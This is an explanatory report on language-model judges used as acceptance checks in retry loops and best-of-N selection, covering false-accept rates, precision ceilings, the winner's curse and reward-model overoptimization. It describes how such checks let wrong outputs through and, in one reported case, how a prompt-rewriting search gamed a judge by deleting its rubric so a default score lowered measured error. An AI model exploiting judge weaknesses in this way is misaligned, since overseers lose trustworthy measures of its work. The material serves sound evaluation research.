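# Language-model judges as acceptance checks under repeated selection

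## Generators, judges and the retry loop

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads an AI system's output and returns a verdict on it. In 2023 researchers used such judges mostly to compare chatbots. Developers now also build them into products, where the system uses the verdict to either release the output or try again.

For example, a retailer might use a language model to answer customer email. A customer writes that a parcel marked as delivered never arrived, and asks for a refund. The model drafts a reply. The software then sends a second model the customer's message, the draft, the retailer's refund policy and an instruction to answer PASS if the reply is accurate, follows the policy and deals with the question, and FAIL otherwise. On a PASS, the software sends the reply. On a FAIL, it discards the draft and requests a new one, and after five failures it hands the ticket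 to a person.

The generator is the model that writes the drafts. The judge is the second model, which receives the judge prompt and returns a verdict of PASS or FAIL. The stopping rule is to send the first draft that passes and give up after five failures. A judge is an acceptance check when its verdict determines whether an output is sent. N is the maximum number of attempts the loop allows on one task, or the number of candidates it draws, so here N is 5. The generator and the judge may well be the same model with different prompts.

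Customer-service companies describe similar acceptance checks. According to Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine*, its support agent compares each reply with the customer's query and the business's own help content before sending it. If a reply fails the safety requirements, the agent tells the customer that it cannot answer and passes the case to human staff instead of retrying. Sierra's *From LLMs to enterprise-grade agents* describes supervisor models that audit every response. On high-risk topics, they can intercept a response, and they can escalate or end the conversation if repairing it would change the meaning or take too long.

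### What a judge reads and returns

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function, R = P<sub>θ</sub>(X, C). X is the output or set of outputs under evaluation, and C is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples and perhaps the earlier conversation). R is the result, and θ is the model's weights, which do not change during judging. Apart from what the model learned in training, the judge therefore has only X and C to go on. If the retailer leaves its refund policy out of the judge prompt, the judge can assess little more than whether a reply sounds like a refund policy.

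R is text, so ordinary code has to extract the label or number from it. This step is easy to forget, and it can introduce errors of its own.

The simplest verdict is accept or reject. A judge can also give a score, say from 1 to 10, which a threshold turns into an accept or a reject. Both methods grade one output at a time. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. With more than two candidates, it can rank them all. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between comparing and scoring. Comparing every pair takes many judgments, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Scoring takes only one judgment per candidate, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and the scores may shift when the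 developer swaps in another judge model.

Pairwise verdicts also depend on the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues sampled two answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and asked judges to compare them in both orders. GPT-4, the most consistent judge in the test, gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. The test was hard because the answers were very similar, sometimes too similar for people to tell apart. A system faces a similar task when it picks among several drafts from one generator. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

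A judge can also check an output against a reference answer. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements. When it was instructed to solve the problem before grading, the failures fell to 6. They fell to 3 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then put that solution in the judge prompt as a reference. Twenty judgements is a tiny sample, but GPT-4 could solve problems that it graded wrongly. The wrong answer in the prompt misled it, and an acceptance check always includes the candidate answer in the prompt.

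### Where LLM judges came from

The same 2023 paper introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge" and reported the first systematic study of the practice. Earlier automatic measures counted how many words an answer shared with a reference text, which is of little use for a request such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. Human ratings were slow and costly. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested whether GPT-4 could replace human raters. They wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from writing to maths, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users chat with two anonymous models and pick a winner.

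On the first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The common claim that LLM judges match people is based on these figures, which exclude ties and comparisons where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were reordered. When ties are included and the changed verdicts are counted as ties, agreement is 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% between humans, compared with 33% for random voting.

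Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. This is more reassuring for ranking chatbots than for a retry loop, where every candidate comes from the same generator and the differences between candidates are presumably small.

The result comes from one strong 2023 judge, tested on questions of general helpfulness. Developers often use a cheaper model as the judge, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that the early studies do not directly show that smaller, locally run models judge as reliably.

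### Retrying, choosing and revising

Developers put a judge's verdict to work in three ways, and the judge's mistakes do different damage in each.

A system can generate outputs from scratch until one passes the judge, then release that one, as the retailer does. The generator gets no feedback on why a draft failed. DSPy, an open-source library for programming language models, has a module of this kind. According to DSPy's *Output Refinement*, the module runs the generator up to N times and returns the first output whose score reaches a threshold, or the highest-scoring output if none does. The developer supplies the scoring function, which can be a simple word count or a call to an LLM judge.

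DSPy calls this module BestOfN, but in the research literature best-of-N usually means drawing all N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. This report uses the research meaning from here on. Under that meaning there is no early stop, and the judge has to rank candidates as well as sort good from bad. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same distinction between verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate independently, and ranking. The code editor Cursor added a best-of-N judge in version 2.2, in December 2025. When a user runs several coding agents on one task in parallel, the judge waits for all of them to finish, examines each solution against the codebase, and recommends one with a comment giving its reasons, but the user decides what to keep.

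The third use is revision after criticism, in which the generator amends its work in response to the judge's explanation. Most loops that agent developers document work this way. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a feature of the company's hosted agent service in which the developer writes a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and a separate grader marks the agent's work against each criterion. The grader runs in its own context window so that the agent's reasoning does not influence its marking. It returns "satisfied" or "needs_revision" with an explanation, and if revision is needed the agent tries again, three times by default and at most twenty. In a worked example from *Outcomes*, by Nowicki and Bhat (2026) of Anthropic, an agent drafts a research brief with citations, and the grader fetches every link and checks every quotation until the brief passes.

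Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that these loops raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over a standard prompting loop in the company's own tests. It also describes how Spiral, a writing tool from the company Every, uses such a loop to score each draft against editorial principles and the customer's voice, and returns only drafts that pass.

Toolkits differ in their judges and stopping rules. Strands Agents' *GoalLoop* builds the judge from the agent's own model unless the developer picks another. It sets no limit on attempts by default, though it prints a warning about that. OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, recommends a judge independent of the agent's model and stops after ten rounds by default. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes a goal command in which an evaluator model checks the user's condition whenever the agent is about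 to stop, and sends the agent back to work until the condition holds or the agent reaches a turn limit.

Retrying and revising can be hard to tell apart. GoalLoop has a setting that makes each attempt resemble a fresh draw by wiping the agent's memory of earlier attempts, but the agent still receives the latest feedback. That feedback contains information about the judge, which a generator in a pure retry loop never receives.

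### Counting a judge's errors

An agreement rate does not distinguish between two mistakes that matter very differently to a retailer. The judge can reject a good reply, which triggers another attempt, or pass a bad one, which reaches the customer. In an invented example, the retailer's staff check 1,000 first drafts by hand and compare their findings with the judge's verdicts.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
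|---|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong replies | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

The true-accept rate is the probability that the judge accepts a correct output, here 720 / 800, or 90%. The false-accept rate is the probability that it accepts a wrong one, 40 / 200, or 20%. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, 720 / 760, or about 95%.

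Precision depends on the generator as well as the judge. If a share p of the outputs is correct, t is the true-accept rate and f the false-accept rate, then

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If the same judge checks drafts for 1,000 harder tickets and only 300 drafts are correct, it accepts 270 correct replies and 140 wrong ones at the same rates. Precision drops to 66%, even though the judge has not changed. For a single task, the same formula gives the precision ceiling, which is the success rate that retrying against a fixed judge approaches but cannot exceed.

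The hand checks in this example are the reference standard, a better measure of quality than the judge, which the retailer uses to find the judge's errors. The reference standard stays outside the loop, unlike a reference answer, which goes into the judge prompt. Sierra's *Who monitors the monitors?* describes testing the company's LLM judges against conversations that its own team had labelled. For code, fuller tests can serve as the reference standard. Stroebl and colleagues used the short test suites of two programming benchmarks as the acceptance check and much longer suites as the reference standard, then counted the programs that passed the short suite but failed the long one.

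A reference standard need not be perfect, and often not all of its scores come from people. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on AI systems that rewrite their own prompts, tested judges of code quality on 54 sets of source files. Engineers had scored 15 of the sets, and a model tuned to match the engineers had scored the other 39. Wahi warns about putting an LLM in this position and concedes having done so here, but the alternative was having no benchmark.

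In the papers, "false positive rate" can mean either the share of wrong outputs that pass, which is the false-accept rate (20% in the table), or the share of passed outputs that are wrong, which is one minus precision (about 5%). Stroebl and colleagues use both quantities. Their mathematical model has a fixed "soundness", the probability of rejecting a wrong solution, and one minus soundness is the false-accept rate. They put that rate at 25% for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. But the "false positive rate" they plot from their experiments rises with the number of attempts, as one minus precision would. They attribute the rise to the mix of tasks, because easy tasks pass within a few attempts and drop out, and passing solutions to the hard tasks that remain are more often wrong.

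### Ordinary outputs and selected outputs

All these rates come from a particular sample of outputs, typically first drafts on a typical mix of tasks. A retry loop releases only the outputs the judge accepted, and its later attempts go disproportionately to tasks the generator is bad at. A judge that does well on ordinary outputs may therefore do worse on outputs selected this way, even if nobody is trying to deceive it.

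Wahi gives an example from an early prototype. A judge rated code from 1 to 5, and a second model kept rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the surrounding code silently filled in a 3 wherever a rating was missing. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system adopted the new instructions. Every component worked as designed, and according to Wahi, the search selected for this fault rather than merely allowing it.

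This is one practitioner's account of a loop in which a model rewrites prompts to improve a score. A generator that simply redraws neither optimizes a score nor uses its earlier failures, but the judge's filtering alone can still make a bad draft more likely to reach the customer. Suppose 2% of the retailer's drafts cite a policy clause that does not exist, and the judge always passes them. A check of 200 first drafts would contain about four, which would be easy to miss. If the judge rejects all other drafts for a particular ticket, the chance that the customer receives the invented clause is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 10%, with five attempts and about 33% with twenty.

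## Retrying until a pass/fail judge says yes

In that last example the judge accepted only the invented clause. On most tickets it would accept some good drafts and some bad ones, and the customer receives the first one accepted. How likely that draft is to be correct depends on the solve rate p (the chance that a fresh draft for this ticket is correct), the judge's true-accept rate t, and its false-accept rate f.

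### The success formula

An attempt can end in three ways. The generator writes a correct draft and the judge accepts it, with probability a = tp. The generator writes a wrong draft and the judge accepts it, with probability f(1 − p). Or the judge rejects the draft and the loop draws another. The judge therefore accepts an attempt, good or bad, with probability

s = tp + f(1 − p).

A correct reply goes out on attempt k if the judge rejects the k − 1 drafts before it and then accepts a correct one. This has probability (1 − s)<sup>k−1</sup>a. Summing over attempts 1 to N gives

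chance of a correct reply within N attempts = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>).

The bracket is the chance that the judge accepts anything within N attempts, and a/s is the judge's precision on this ticket. As N grows, the bracket approaches 1, so the chance of success approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. The chance of sending a wrong reply has the same form, with f(1 − p) in place of a.

For a ticket with p = 0.3 and the retailer's judge, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a is 0.27 and s is 0.41. With one attempt, the customer gets a correct reply 27% of the time, a wrong one 14% of the time, and otherwise no reply. The rates of correct and wrong replies rise to 61% and 32% with five attempts, and to 66% and 34% with no limit.

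Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the formula for a system that draws all N drafts and picks one at random from those the judge accepts. Sending the first accepted draft is equivalent, because the drafts arrive in random order. In Iyengar's simulations on competitive programming tasks, stopping early reached the same success rate at 5 to 25% lower cost.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) applies the same algebra to agents that check every step before moving on. The loop makes 1/s attempts per step on average. If each accepted step is wrong with probability q, a chain of n steps contains at least one mistake with probability 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. At 95% precision per step, a twenty-step task has a 64% chance of containing at least one mistake.

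### Why more attempts do not raise precision on one task

N appears only in the bracket, so the attempt limit affects how often the loop delivers an output but not the quality of that output. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same result for chains of reasoning, where the error rate among accepted steps does not depend on the attempt limit if the check is fixed.

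The reason is easier to see in odds. At p = 0.3, the odds that a draft is correct are 3 to 7. The judge is 4.5 times as likely to accept a correct draft as a wrong one (0.9 / 0.2), so the odds that an accepted draft is correct are 13.5 to 7, a probability of 66%. The factor of 4.5 applies only once, because the judge's earlier rejections were of other drafts and are no evidence that this one is correct.

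On a hard task with p = 0.02, the odds start at 2 to 98, and the same factor gives a ceiling of only 8%. Reaching 90% with the same true-accept rate would require a false-accept rate of 0.2% instead of 20%.

The formula assumes that drafts for one task are independent and that the judge's rates on that task stay constant. Iyengar notes that duplicate or near-duplicate drafts violate the independence assumption, especially at large N.

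Wrong rejections do harm when a check rejects every correct solution to a task, because t is then zero and the loop runs until it hits its limit. Stroebl and colleagues argue that wrong rejections are harmless because the system can always draw again, but add that it is unclear whether any check rejects every correct solution in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026) has since found that some do. It tests checking programs that language models write for agent tasks, not LLM verdicts, but the same reasoning applies to both. Programs that rejected every test case for their task, right or wrong, produced 88 to 96% of each model's wrong rejections. About a third of the programs in one batch of 222 did this.

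### Hard tasks stay in the loop longest

Real workloads mix tasks of varying difficulty, so precision across the whole workload falls as N grows. Suppose half the retailer's tickets are easy, with p = 0.3, and half are hard, with p = 0.02, and the judge has the same rates on both. The ceilings are then about 0.66 for the easy tickets and 0.08 for the hard ones.

| Attempts allowed | Correct reply sent | Wrong reply sent | Nothing sent | Precision |
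|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 17% | 69% | 46% |
| 2 | 23% | 29% | 48% | 45% |
| 5 | 34% | 48% | 19% | 41% |
| 10 | 37% | 59% | 5% | 38% |
| No limit | 37% | 63% | 0% | 37% |

More attempts raise the share of tickets that get a correct reply from 14% to 37%, but the share that get a wrong reply grows faster, from 17% to 63%. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first five attempts. Going from five to ten adds about 3 percentage points of correct replies and 11 of wrong ones.

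The judge accepts 41% of attempts on easy tickets and 21% on hard ones, so easy tickets tend to leave the loop sooner. By the sixth attempt, four out of five remaining tickets are hard. As a result, only about 26% of drafts that pass on the sixth attempt are correct, compared with 46% of those that pass on the first, even though neither the judge nor the generator has got worse.

Problems do vary this much in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on problems from the MATH benchmark. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on 96% of problems. The measured rate is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

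Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, ran the retry loop with LLM judges. They used twelve open models as generators and judges, in every combination, and allowed up to ten attempts per problem. If the judge rejected all ten, they kept the last. They predicted each pair's improvement as the judge's precision minus the generator's accuracy, which can be measured with one round of judging. The predictions tracked the actual gains, more closely at ten attempts than at three.

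This is useful for comparing judges, but the correlation shows which pairs gain more, and a developer would also want to know how much they gain. When tasks vary in difficulty, unlimited retrying leads to the average of the tasks' individual ceilings. In the table that average is 37%, so the 46% precision on first drafts would overstate it.

### Asking again about the same draft

Everything so far assumes that each verdict is on a new draft. A loop can also send the judge a draft it has already rejected. This might happen because the software treats a FAIL like a network error and repeats the call, or because the generator resubmits its work unchanged.

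Asking the judge about the same draft repeatedly weakens the check itself, which drawing fresh drafts never does. If the judge accepts a wrong draft 20% of the time and each call is independent, the chance that it accepts that draft at least once in ten calls is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. A correct draft is almost certain to pass too. The judge is then only 1.12 times as likely to accept a correct draft as a wrong one, and on the ticket with p = 0.3 the ceiling drops from 66% to 32%, barely better than the 30% from sending a draft at random.

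The 89% is a worst case because repeated calls are not fully independent. Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability of acceptance. Suppose a quarter of wrong drafts each have an 80% chance of being accepted on any call, and the rest are never accepted. The false-accept rate on a single call is still 20%, but ten calls raise it only to 25%. If the judge always repeats its first verdict, more calls do not raise the rate at all.

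How close a real judge comes to either extreme depends partly on the model. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had four open models and two frontier models judge the same human-graded proofs repeatedly. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate than the frontier ones but up to about 25% less consistent with themselves. So the cheap judges that developers like to put in a loop are also the most likely to change their verdicts when the same draft is resubmitted. The obvious precaution is to store the verdict with the draft and treat it as final.

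### From coverage to delivered answers

Much of the enthusiasm for retrying came from measurements of coverage, the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. Coverage is the probability of success with a perfect judge (t = 1 and f = 0). In that case, the formula gives 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, which has a ceiling of 1.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 candidates per problem. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, kept rising as the number of candidates grew by several orders of magnitude. On 128 MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 candidates to 98.44% with 10,000. On a set of real software bugs, where the project's own tests checked each fix, another open model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%.

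Maths answers come without such tests, so a system needs another way to choose among the candidates. Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, and a reward model, which is trained to score outputs. Over the same range of samples, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar, using the same released samples, puts majority voting near 43% and coverage at 98%. For more than half the problems, therefore, at least one sample was correct but the vote did not select it.

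*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains the stall. Coverage only requires the model to produce the correct answer at least once, while voting requires that answer to be the most common one. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples therefore raises coverage without changing the result of the vote.

Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to easier, grade-school problems. Over 90% were sound, even on problems the model rarely solved, so a better judge would have had more than lucky guesses to find.

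### Unit tests as an imperfect judge

Later in 2024, Stroebl and colleagues studied what happens when the check lets some wrong answers through, using the short and long test suites described earlier. For most models, they had at least 200 programs per task in the HumanEval benchmark and 50 per task in the MBPP benchmark. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o.

Of the programs that passed the short tests, a larger share failed the longer tests when the model was weaker. The relationship was close to linear across model families, and tasks with poor short tests accounted for most of it. Many of the wrong programs were nearly right. One converted decimals to integers, which the short tests missed because they contained only integers. Another could not handle an empty list.

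This means a weak model's success rate can never exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct, however many times it retries. If a stronger model is right more often than that on its first try, the weak model cannot catch up. Many of the models fell short of GPT-4o for this reason.

The researchers then added a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and a task with no passing program scored 0. Computation carried no penalty. Even so, the best number of attempts was small once mistakes were penalized. With a 4-point penalty, it was five or fewer for all four models shown. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

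Their mathematical model shows what causes the turning point. Like the retailer's tickets, its tasks are of two kinds. Values fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval make 58% of tasks easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Out of 100 tasks, the first attempt delivers about 56 correct programs and 11 wrong ones. The second adds 8.5 correct and 6.1 wrong, and the third adds 2.8 correct and 3.9 wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm, even the first attempt does more harm than good.

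The exact stopping points are not a reliable guide for an LLM judge. The models are old, and the tasks are short exercises. The tests in this set-up never rejected a correct program, and no LLM judge can match that. The decline was also much more gradual for some model families than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. But the mechanism requires only a check that accepts some wrong answers and tasks that differ in difficulty, and a retailer has both.

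### Stronger generators and the false-accept rate

Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. The chance that a wrong program passes the short tests rose with the ability of the model that wrote it, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking the 17 models by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by false-accept rate (rank correlation 0.97), and the result on MBPP was nearly the same.

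Both findings are right, because Iyengar measured the false-accept rate and Stroebl and colleagues measured one minus precision. The table below combines Iyengar's false-accept rates for the two models with invented solve rates, and all correct programs pass.

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, out of 1,000 | 100 | 870 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 130 |
| False-accept rate | 1.5% | 31% |
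| Wrong programs that pass | 14 | 40 |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 4% |

The stronger model's incorrect programs are about twenty times as likely to pass as the weaker model's, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are still more likely to be correct.

A better model's mistakes pass more often, probably because they are smaller. A weak model's wrong program often fails on ordinary inputs, which any test will catch. A strong model's wrong program handles ordinary inputs but fails on a case that the short tests leave out. The strong model's failures may also be concentrated in the tasks with the poorest tests.

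A judge's false-accept rate therefore depends on both the judge and the generator. Switching to a better generator usually helps overall, but the old false-accept rate no longer applies, and precision will improve by less than that rate would predict. Iyengar found that resetting the threshold for each generator removed the effect when the check was a score with a threshold, but this fix isn't available for a pass/fail test suite, which has no threshold.

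### Answers that took many attempts

If hard tasks stay in the loop longest, answers that needed more attempts should be wrong more often. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They had Qwen3-8B write up to eight answers to each of a set of maths problems and compared each final answer with an answer key. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get a pass, leaving out those where every answer passed. Three mathematicians with PhDs graded 100 passing answers from each group without knowing which group an answer came from.

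They judged 28% of the passing answers wrong where two attempts had been enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the rise from 28% to 49% is too large to be chance.

These figures are surprisingly high for a check against an answer key, probably because "wrong" here includes correct final answers with broken reasoning. Rao and colleagues prompted their LLM graders to count such answers as failures, and their examples include answers that reach the right number through nonsense. So the percentages should not be read as error rates for final answers, but the trend is what the arithmetic predicts.

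The LLM graders' results showed the same trend, but they failed far fewer answers than the mathematicians did. In the group that took five to eight attempts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B failed 24.4% and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct failed 12.6%. If the mathematicians' 49% is right, the first model accepted at least half of the faulty answers and the second nearly three quarters.

### How often LLM judges accept wrong answers

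The retailer's 20% is invented, and published rates for LLM judges are often worse. Iyengar pooled the verdicts of eight LLM judges on answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to 500 MATH problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. It therefore accepted correct answers at only 1.8 times the rate of wrong ones, compared with 4.5 times for the retailer's judge. On a task with p = 0.3, the ceiling would be 44%.

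*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a lower figure for the same benchmark from work by Cai and colleagues, in which an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. The survey concludes that model-based judges lean towards accepting, though not in every case. Rates also vary by subject. When a weak judge marked answers against written criteria, its false-accept rate, measured against a panel of frontier models, was 10.3% in medicine and 19.8% in science.

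The problem persists in newer models. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Most accepted nearly all correct answers, but several also accepted a substantial share of wrong ones.

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still accept most wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but a judge that accepted everything would have scored 80.5%, because that is the share of questions GPT-5.5 got right. If Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 95% of the correct answers, it must have accepted about 62% of the wrong ones to end up at 84%.

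Judges with similar accuracy can also err in different directions. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared judges' explanations with those of human graders. The judges sometimes erred by accepting partial evidence for a whole criterion, and sometimes by adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive.

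The pattern Iyengar found with unit tests seems to hold for LLM judges too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which the judge had no reference answer. As the generators got stronger, the share of wrong answers the judge rejected fell from 68% to 17%, so its false-accept rate rose from 32% to 83%. At 83%, even a judge that accepted every correct answer would be only 1.2 times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one.

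## Choosing the highest-scored output of many

A pass/fail check treats all accepted drafts alike. Under best-of-N, the retailer's system instead sends the draft with the highest score. It always sends a draft, and it uses more of the judge's information because it chooses a draft scored 9 over one scored 7.

A draft can get the highest score because it is the best or because the judge overrated it most, and usually both contribute. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. When bidders can only estimate what an item is worth, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies the term to best-of-N.

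### How far the winning score overstates quality

Suppose the quality of drafts for one ticket is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the judge's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected winning score is 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50.

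Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the quality behind such a score. With both means at zero it is

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's expected quality is about 1.25 and the other 1.25 of its score is error in its favour. This error is the overstatement, the amount by which the judge's score for the selected output exceeds the output's true quality on the same scale.

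| Candidates (N) | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected quality | Quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Both the overstatement and the true quality grow with N. The customer gets a better reply from 100 drafts than from 16, even though the score exaggerates the improvement by a factor of two. Gao and colleagues point out that if this kind of overstatement were the only error, true quality would always rise with the score, so any fall in quality needs another explanation.

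An overstated score does harm when someone reads it as a measurement of quality. A team that moves from 16 drafts to 100 and tracks the average score of the replies it sends will see a gain of 1.05, although quality has risen by only 0.52. Halving every score would correct the overstatement but would not change which draft is chosen, because the drafts would stay in the same order.

In the last two columns, the imperfect judge delivers 71% of a perfect judge's gain at every N above 1. That share equals the correlation between score and quality across drafts for the ticket (0.71), so the correlation can be used to estimate how much of the gain a judge will deliver.

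### When more candidates make the output worse

The quality of the chosen output can fall as N grows if the judge occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as quality plus error and examines how the quality of outputs scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. Increasing N in best-of-N selection has a similar effect to raising the threshold, because the winning score rises with N.

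The paper proves two results for errors that are independent of quality. If the error has light enough tails, meaning that extreme values become rare faster than any exponential curve, expected quality keeps rising with stronger selection for as long as the generator can produce better outputs. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, expected quality falls back to the generator's average, so the selection achieves nothing. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

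A very high score can come from high quality, a large error, or some of each. When errors are heavy-tailed, a huge error is by far the most likely cause, so a very high score is almost no evidence of quality.

Suppose a second judge scores 99% of drafts perfectly, but adds a huge bonus of a size unrelated to quality to a random 1%. In a test on first drafts, this judge would look nearly perfect. But if any of the N drafts gets a bonus, the draft with the largest bonus wins, and its expected quality is 0. With 16 drafts, the winner's overall expected quality is 1.50, compared with 1.25 for the noisy judge in the table. It peaks at about 1.53 with 25 drafts, then drops to 0.92 with 100 and practically 0 with 1,000.

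Errors without heavy tails can also do harm if they are concentrated in poor outputs. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the judge makes errors only on mediocre outputs, and its errors average zero at every level of quality. Nearly all extreme scores then go to mediocre outputs, because a large error on a mediocre output is more likely than an exceptional output.

If the judge consistently overrates bad outputs, quality can fall below that of a single random draft. If it gives its top score to the 2% of the retailer's drafts that cite an invented policy clause, and to no others, the customer receives the invented clause 28% of the time with 16 drafts and 87% of the time with 100. The retry loop produced these rates only on tickets where the judge rejected every other draft, but best-of-N produces them even when other drafts are good, because the drafts with the invented clause outscore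 them.

Researchers have not settled which of the two mechanisms matters more for real scorers. Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two open reward models, on random text and on ordinary chatbot output, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores, but the scores they found were only modest. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality cannot make quality fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the declines other researchers have measured come from errors that depend on quality.

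Either way, the usual tests measure reward models on the wrong outputs. *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes that developers grade these models by averages over ordinary outputs, while best-of-N selects from the tiny fraction with the highest scores. In its analysis, the tail of the score distribution determines whether quality can decline, and the correlation between score and quality determines the N at which the decline appears.

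### Precision at the top of the score range

For outputs that are either right or wrong, Iyengar proves a counterpart to the retry loop's precision ceiling. As N grows, the success rate of best-of-N approaches the share of correct outputs among those that get the judge's highest possible score. With enough candidates, at least one will almost certainly get that score, and best-of-N then selects from the outputs with that score.

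Suppose 90% of the retailer's drafts that score 8 or more on a ticket are correct, but only 60% of those that score 10. A loop that retries until a draft scores at least 8 approaches 90% success, while best-of-N with the same judge approaches 60% as N grows. If 98% of the drafts that score 10 were correct, best-of-N would be the better choice. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't show which method is better, so a developer has to check the top-scoring drafts by hand.

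In Iyengar's data, picking the highest-scored answer worked well on some tasks and poorly on others. Weaver, a published system, combines the outputs of many weak judges and reward models into one score. On 500 MATH problems, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86 to 93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% when LLM judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right only about 43% of the time, below the 46 to 49% from a single call to an LLM judge. On real software bugs, a language model estimated the probability that each fix was right, and picking the fix with the highest estimate beat every fixed threshold tested when there were at least two candidates.

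### Rise and fall with trained reward models

Much of the evidence on best-of-N comes from trained reward models rather than prompted judges. A reward model outputs a single number instead of text, and developers train it on pairs of answers labelled to show which one people preferred.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. A small model then picked the answer it scored highest out of n, and the large model scored that answer.

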